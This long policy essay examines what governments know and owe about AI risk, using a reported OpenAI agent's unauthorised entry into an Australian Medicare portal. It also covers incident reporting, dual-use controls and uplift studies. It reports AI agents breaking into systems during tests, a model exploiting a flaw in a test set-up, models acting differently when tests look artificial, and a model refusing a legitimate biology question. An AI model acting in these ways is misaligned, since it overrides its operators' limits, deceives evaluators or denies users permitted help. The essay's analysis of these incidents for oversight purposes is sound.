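The Australian government had no comparable power over OpenAI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. This was partly the government's choice. In 2025 it had dropped plans for ten mandatory guardrails, as Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported, and it scrapped a promised advisory body after spending almost $200,000 on the search for experts. In April 2026 ministers said in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks.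 Those laws mostly require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it, so they don't help when the organisation has not noticed the breach.

#### 11 August: OpenAI finds out

OpenAI discovered the entry 54 days after it happened. By then Australia knew about Hugging Face, but it still did not know about the portal. That week, its new AI Safety Institute released its first publication, a study of what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026).

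Ministers could have asked every frontier developer whether its agents had entered an Australian system. They could not have compelled an answer, though OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, notes that the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and had retained a lobbying firm since July, and cites released emails in which its representatives coordinated announcements with ministers' offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said afterwards that he did not know what Altman had known at the time. Information Age's timeline records no question from Canberra before September, although the documents mainly concern the response to the breach and might not show one.

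#### 10 September: the email

OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs thirty days after finding the entry. The message arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

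A court would probably date the state's knowledge from the email's arrival or soon after, since an agency that invites warnings at an address can hardly deny receiving them. OpenAI's delay was much longer, and the company knew how to reach ministers directly. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But the government was responsible for its own nine-day delay, which a faster report from OpenAI would not have shortened.

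Once the state knew about the incident, it had ways to find out more. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Australian Government (2024) had also set up a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can request information about an incident and in some cases require it. But the board examines known incidents, so it cannot discover unknown ones. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, says the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, the explanation is odd, because the victim was a government agency.

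#### 24 September: the public learns

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in New York, 98 days after the entry and two weeks after the email. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first. Some delay was reasonable, because announcing a weakness before repairing it invites others to use it.

On the same day, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing laws and information-sharing were adequate, and called for advice on what firms should report, above what threshold and to whom. The government was already considering compulsory reporting. Six days earlier, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) had linked to a news story on proposed national rules that included it, in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*.

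Stone asked officials how much staff time and outside help the investigation had taken and how much work it had postponed, and nobody could tell him. He also points out that the AI company holds almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs. A server's own logs may show that somebody entered, but they will not show what instructions the agent had or whether the same model has visited other sites.

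#### 10 November: eighteen recommendations

The government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the findings secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents carried out by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for developers and others who disclose. The protection would be modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information companies give them about a cyberattack.

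Ministers' public statements went further than what the reviewers had written. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement contains no threshold, no start date and nothing on protecting reported information. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create a new regulator, and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic had told a parliamentary inquiry in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that for now notification was at their discretion.

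Because the findings are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the review faulted Services Australia as well as OpenAI. Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber protections "really good", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the agency noticing nothing for 84 days, though a low-value statistics portal may not be representative of Australia's other systems.

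### When such events became foreseeable

The answer depends on how specifically one describes the event. People have long expected computers to do unintended things, but nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter this portal on that night in June. Courts normally ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

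Before June, Australia could foresee that someone might use AI to break into a neglected government website, because its own advisory had warned agencies of a "vulnerability storm". The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) had published a similar warning by 23 June. According to Cyber Daily, they described unsupported old technology as a strategic liability that attackers could easily exploit. Following the advice to repair or retire such systems would have helped whether the intruder was a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

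Developers could foresee earlier than any government that their own agents might break into systems without being asked. In September 2024 OpenAI described a security exercise in which its o1 model, given a broken task, had reached the answer through a fault in the test's set-up. Nobody outside the company was harmed, but the pattern was visible. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily, and that their warnings went unheeded. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

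Governments had no access to the staff warnings or the April incidents, and in June there was no widely known case of an agent breaking into a public body. It would be harsh to say that Australia should have foreseen such a break-in on 18 June, unless one thinks it should already have been testing agents or requiring reports. But by the end of July two leading developers had lost control of agents during tests, and from then on a government could reasonably be expected to ask what else had happened.

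The same dates limit any Australian complaint against the United States. The Hugging Face attack came after the entry, so it could not have warned Washington in time to prevent it. But the attack did give Washington a reason to make developers search their records and to pass on what they found. Canberra learned of the entry about six weeks later.

### How a government can find out

#### Testing institutes

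The British and American institutes learn what a model can do by running it on difficult tasks, often with the developer's safeguards reduced. They do this by agreement, and neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. Cooperating companies lend their engineers, explain unexpected results and hand over versions that a hostile regulator might have to go to court to obtain. But the developer decides which model to hand over and when, and can stop cooperating.

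A more serious gap is that governments have built these arrangements around public release. The Trump administration's June order, for example, invites access shortly before release. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an internal model, so a test tied to release might not have happened by June. Institutes would need access when a company first lets a model act on the open internet. Even then, models sometimes behave differently when a situation looks artificial, so a test may not show how they will behave in use. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to do the assessments under its new law, but the Australian Computer Society has asked where the qualified testers will come from.

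#### A clearinghouse for early warnings

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a central government office to receive warnings about dangerous capabilities. A developer or outside researcher who found, say, that a new model could discover serious software flaws would report it to the office. The office would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to those who could prepare, such as the agency responsible for power grids or the companies whose software was at risk. It would not decide whether the developer could release the model.

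The proposal is fairly cheap, and it fits diffuse risk well, because a warning about what one model can do is also a warning about what its competitors and open-weight successors will do some months later. It would also make clear where to send a report, which a public tip-off inbox in Canberra clearly did not. But the office would know only what finders chose or were obliged to tell it, and its files would be extremely attractive to spies. A clearinghouse for reports of what models can do, such as break into hospitals, would also not necessarily receive reports of incidents, such as a developer's agent having broken into a portal last month. The portal's owner needs to receive that kind of report first.

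#### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before the company has acknowledged it, as the warnings inside OpenAI suggest. But employment law mainly protects people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, and careless testing of an AI model may be neither. Current and former AI employees made this point in an open letter in June 2024, shortly after the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing their equity. OpenAI dropped the practice.

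California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, protects staff who assess safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection is a useful fallback, but it relies on an employee being brave, correct and aware of whom to contact. It works best as a check on a company that is already required to report, because the employee can then point to a clear breach.

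#### Compulsory incident reports

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A contained break-in at a company that hosts AI models does not obviously have any of these results. The act also generally excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the attack came out of a test.

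Neither argument is conclusive. Stolen or damaged data might count as serious harm to property, and the Commission treats a developer's duties as running through a model's whole life, starting with its training. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, with a first report due within five days. But signing the code is voluntary, and a developer would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting. It would be even harder to fit the Medicare entry into the act's definition, since the agent took aggregate statistics and file names.

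California's law has a similar gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Lawmakers have understandably tried to spare companies from reporting trivia, but the definition also excludes near misses that a government could learn from before anyone is hurt.

### What aviation does with near misses

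On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and identifying details, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports against those who send them, and will normally waive the penalty for an accidental breach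 of the rules if the pilot reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

The EU made reporting compulsory as well. Under a 2014 regulation, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Employers and the state generally may not penalise someone for an honest mistake revealed in a report, but people who act wilfully or show gross disregard for an obvious risk lose this protection. The Commission publishes the list of reportable occurrences, so pilots do not have to judge for themselves whether an event is serious enough to report.

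Australia's fourth recommendation is similar, but aviation mainly protects individuals who admit a mistake. The proposed Australian protections would cover AI developers, which are large companies with lawyers and a commercial reason to delay. Promising not to use a prompt report as evidence for a fine might be justified if it means the government hears about an incident within days. It would be a mistake if the promise covered a company that had waited a month, or if it prevented victims from suing. Engineers who raise an alarm inside the company probably deserve stronger protection than the company does.

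Pilots also have a personal reason to want the next crew warned, because they are aboard the aircraft, whereas an AI engineer is nowhere near the hospital or website that an agent may damage. Airlines broadly agree on what a near miss is, but AI developers do not. If an agent that tries to open a restricted page and gives up counted as one, developers could produce millions of reports. Altman has spoken of petabytes of logs to work through, and Services Australia took a day and a half to notice one email. A useful list of reportable AI incidents would probably start with any access that the system's owner had not authorised, whatever the damage, and leave failed attempts to regular summaries.

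### Acting on weak evidence

Critics of early intervention argue that warnings are often wrong, and this can be true even when a test is good by ordinary standards. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models have some dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 90 per cent of those models but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 models tested, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. A government that banned every flagged model would ban about two harmless models for each dangerous one, and the public would lose whatever good the harmless ones could have done.

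The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how this can go wrong. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in which one man died, officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and officials stopped the campaign in December. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

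The same separation answers much of the objection for AI. A flagged model can go through a second, more expensive test while the company delays giving it internet access. As with the precautionary principle, weak evidence much more easily justifies cheap measures that improve the evidence than it justifies a long ban, which may keep people from learning that the warning was false.

The objection still has some force. Information-gathering rules can grow into a licensing system without anyone deciding to create one, and officials who hold an alarming report will feel pressure to act on it even if it is unsound. Holding such information also increases their legal exposure. Under *Osman*, for instance, authorities that know of a real and immediate threat can be obliged to respond, so a cautious ministry might prefer not to ask. Constructive knowledge is the law's main remedy for that temptation,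 and it is weakest where no statute has produced information that the ministry could ignore.

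## Dual-use technology: one system, good and bad purposes

Even when a government knows what a model can do, dual use makes it harder to decide how to respond. Istanbul could have vented the methane at the Ümraniye rubbish tip without depriving anyone of anything. But banning a model that finds software flaws would deprive hospitals of a tool for repairing them, and doing nothing would leave extortionists free to use it, so either choice would harm people the government ought to protect.

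This limits what we can expect of a state. We can't reasonably ask it to abolish something that people also depend on, but we can ask it to separate the harmful uses from the useful ones as far as it reasonably can. Lawmakers have long dealt with this problem. Chlorine, for example, makes drinking water safe, but the German army also used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. Laws on chemicals and germs forbid certain purposes, list dangerous items and restrict who may obtain them, often all at once.

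### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 member states, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against poison gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same chlorine that a waterworks stores to treat water becomes a chemical weapon if an air force fills bombs with it. This definition applies even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists. In 2023 the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

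The clause on types and quantities helps because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only grams of nerve agent, so an inspector who finds tonnes does not have to guess the owner's intentions.

The treaty's lists, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors watch. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no state may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a raw material for mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics. Companies that handle these chemicals above set amounts must declare them, and international inspectors can visit their plants to check for weapons. (Separate laws deal with accidents at chemical plants.)

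Lists are easy to apply but go out of date. When attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not name the Novichok nerve agents they used. Member states agreed to add them the following year. The convention's purpose test already covered these agents, so their absence from the schedules did not make them lawful weapons.

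Every member state must also pass criminal laws that apply the treaty's prohibitions to private people. In March 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and had no law specifically against making sarin until about a month after the attack. The American law later seemed too broad. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach such an ordinary local crime.

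### Germs and mail-order DNA

A few cells of a living pathogen can grow into many, so the law concentrates on who has access rather than on quantity. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist links, bought plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress tightened control of transfers the next year. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, it also required laboratories that keep listed pathogens to register and their staff to pass a security check. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist with authorised access at the army's own biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

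US rules from July 2026 extend federal oversight of risky research from a list of specified pathogens to potentially any biological agent, if the research could produce certain dangerous outcomes, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

People can use synthetic DNA to get around controls on stored pathogens. A laboratory can send a sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships the DNA, and researchers can now make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

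Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily, and American officials at first only advised them, starting with the federal health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier, argues for binding rules. Screening costs money and delays orders, he says, so a company that skips it may win the customer. He also warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the screening databases.

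#### Screening rules at the end of 2026

In 2024 the White House tied screening of DNA orders to federal research money. Under its framework, suppliers were to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In October 2026 the standard was due to shift from judging a sequence by what it resembles to judging it by what it does, but the promised guidance on applying the new standard was still missing at the start of that month (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

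The administration replaced the framework on 5 November. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding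 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI says that a future administration could revise it, and that NIST's part depends on available funding. Congress could close the gap by passing a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the commerce secretary require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill has a similar aim. Neither had passed when NTI wrote on 12 November.

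王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, cites a *Science* article in which biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that someone could split an order for short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use. The rules also don't apply outside the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

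Access controls also have to let legitimate users through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and legitimate buyers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily.

### Forbidding harmful uses of AI

Under a purpose test for AI, the law punishes people who misuse a model but does not restrict the model itself. Laws against fraud and computer crime already work this way, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

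*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for regulating uses. One model may assess job applicants, draft legal documents and write children's stories, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Regulators can easily measure these properties, but they predict harm poorly, so rules for the whole model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers target particular uses and their effects, and consider the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including constraints outside the AI system. DNA screening fits this advice well because it can block a step in making a weapon, whichever model the attacker used.

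The usual objection to rules on use is that they work only on people who obey them or whom the police can find. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans can lose its licence, but a ransomware gang has none and may be on another continent. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, therefore wanted safeguards in place well before anyone could download a model. A purpose test would also have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because nobody involved had a harmful purpose.

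The two positions mostly concern different harms, so they conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues draw many of their examples from hiring, lending and housing, where regulators already know what a bad decision looks like. Fist and colleagues were worried about weapons and hacking. A government could leave loans to the banking regulator and still require tests before a company releases a model that can attack hospitals. The main disagreement is whether such tests work, since Wang and colleagues argue that scores on tests of general ability are weak evidence of performance in real tasks.

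### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the AI counterpart of a chemical schedule. It specifies a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a known pathogen, and the precautions for any model that has it. Developers wrote many of the existing thresholds themselves, and some statutes now rely on thresholds too.

Identifying a dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder than identifying sarin with an instrument, because the result depends on how testers phrase their requests, what software they connect to the model and how long they persist. A list of dangerous abilities will also leave out any that nobody has thought of, as the chemical weapons schedules left out Novichok. Experts are still fairly favourable to thresholds. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about thresholds that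 a third party would set and that would halt development or release. Between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that these would be effective, compared with 70 to 91 per cent for incident reporting. Fewer than one in ten of the experts came from industry.

### Marginal risk

A threshold may also cover abilities that criminals already have. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what existing tools allow, including search engines, textbooks and older models. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each try to trick a pensioner, and 50 succeed with existing tools. If 60 would succeed with a new model, its marginal harm is ten frauds, and it would be unfair to attribute all 60 to it. Fist and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model may add little risk if others with the same abilities are already widely available. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since delaying the release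 of a new model does little harm if older tools do nearly as much good.

How dangerous a new model looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. If each model raises a criminal's chance of success by 10 per cent over its predecessor, every release looks harmless, but ten releases multiply the chance by about 2.6. A developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with what its rivals offer at the time. A government can make rules for all developers at once, so it has good reason to use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

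### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers have tried to measure marginal risk directly in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

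Participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a type of virus that gene therapists use and that is not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

Only four people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those without it. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. Among model users, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and a larger share of model users reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

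A difference of one person proves very little. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

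To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but it does not rule out a considerable effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which is a reason for some caution.

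Other evidence looks more alarming. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with access to LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. One explanation for the difference between the two studies' results is tacit knowledge, the feel for handling liquids and fragile molecules gained through years of practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera expects it to limit what AI can add, at least for now. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), however, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

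Another possible explanation is that the models often gave the novices wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this by reanalysing the transcripts for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They also found that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, part of the obstacle may already be gone.

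The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which would be hard to obtain in secret. They also paid the participants, so the trial could not show whether having a model encourages more people to try. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers adds that the trial tested only one kind of threat, a novice doing work they could not otherwise do. Assessing the threat from teams of experts would take a separate, more difficult study.

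The post recommends running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, so two a year would take more than a third of the American testing centre's annual budget. METR suggests developers could share the cost. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, so the results could only describe an earlier generation.

### What developers reported in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help inexperienced people make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Developers have become more worried since then.

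In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The reported uplift is compatible with the trial, which tested beginners using models from a year earlier. Skilled teams are more likely to notice when a model's advice is wrong.

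The findings on cybersecurity were more serious. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "High" level of cyber capability, as a precaution. By September, in *Path to Astra*, it had placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical". Computer-based tests are much better evidence in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has already done most of what an attacker would need, whereas a model that answers questions about viruses has not done the lab work of growing one.

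Both companies were assessing their own products. A finding of danger can cost a developer sales by delaying a release, but it also advertises how powerful the model is, so it is unclear which way any bias would run. Companies may also classify a model as dangerous only because they cannot prove otherwise, as OpenAI did in February. Independent testing would help to show whether the companies' findings were biased and whether the models are in fact dangerous.

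### Tiered access

The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This kind of tiered access gives defenders more capability than the public. Fist and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, with identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, and a first release to small trusted groups.

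Tiered access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this head start may last only a few months. A bank with a security team can repair many flaws in three months, but a small hospital without one may not even apply for access. A government that relies on tiered access therefore needs to pay somebody to use the tools on behalf of such hospitals.

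Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to ask. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by a researcher, describes a question about removing human cells from patients' samples to make infections easier to identify. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert colleague gave two of the answers 85 per cent. This was one question graded by one person, but in this case the restriction stopped only people using Claude.

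Deciding who counts as a defender is also hard. Harris got his plague bacteria with a false letterhead, and Ivins, if the FBI was right, needed no deception to reach his anthrax. Customer checks would need to cover how people use a model as well as who they are, much as the chemical treaty considers types and quantities. A security firm scanning its client's network and a stranger scanning 500 hospitals may send very similar requests, but their patterns of use differ.

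The companies currently make these decisions themselves. A government with a duty to protect hospitals could require them to publish their criteria, reserve places for public bodies and give researchers a quick way to appeal refusals. It would have much less influence over a foreign developer, so Britain, for example, would probably have to negotiate its hospitals' access to the higher tier of an American model.

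## Diffusion: many developers and copyable models

Tiered access and pre-release testing bind only developers that agree to them or that a government can compel. Once more companies reach the same level of capability, and some publish their models' weights, controlling any one company protects the public less. Governments still have a duty to protect the public. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the European Court of Human Rights expected Italy to organise a response to illegal dumping, though not to stop every dumper. For AI, that means using whatever control is still possible and preparing for when it fails.

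### Twenty developers

The calculation for the fifty dams also applies to AI companies. Suppose that three companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0 per cent. With twenty such companies it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent, even though no company has become more careless. The 1 per cent is invented, because nobody knows the real figure, but it is good enough for comparing policies towards the twenty companies.

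| What the government achieves | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18.2 per cent |
| Removes the risk entirely at three companies | 15.7 per cent |
| Halves the risk at fifteen companies | 11.8 per cent |
| Halves the risk at all twenty | 9.5 per cent |

As with the dams, modest rules that cover nearly every company reduce risk more than strict rules that cover a few, but only if the companies are equally dangerous. If the three leaders each had a 4 per cent chance and the other seventeen 0.5 per cent, the total would be about the same, at 18.8 per cent. Making the leaders safe would then cut it to 8.2 per cent. A government that regulates only the leaders assumes that most of the risk lies with them, which is reasonable while they are far ahead.

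The multiplication is valid only if the companies fail independently, and they probably would not. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times). If a technique that every company relies on stopped working, several could lose control of their models in the same year.

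In the extreme case, either all twenty companies fail together or none does. The chance of a year with any disaster drops from 18.2 per cent to 1 per cent, but such a year brings twenty disasters at once. The average is still 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 disasters a year, or one every five years. Hospitals and police cope much better with one emergency at a time, so shared weaknesses make preparation more valuable. They also mean that a single better safety method, which a government could pay for and give away, might reduce the risk at every company.

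Copying also breaks the assumption of independence. Ten thousand copies of the same open-weight model share its faults, so they amount to more than one risk but fewer than ten thousand separate ones. A criminal refused by nineteen companies can go to the twentieth, so halving the risk at fifteen of them does almost nothing to prevent misuse. The table is therefore a fair guide to accidents, such as an agent escaping from a test, but not to misuse, where the risk depends mainly on what the most capable unrestricted model can do.

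### How much time control buys

A criminal shut out of the best closed models can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open-weight models in 2024. Its *Recommendations* defines the "policymaking runway" as the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. A government that controls the leading closed models well gains roughly this much time.

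Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can also train a model specifically for public tests, so open-weight models may be further behind in real work than their scores suggest.

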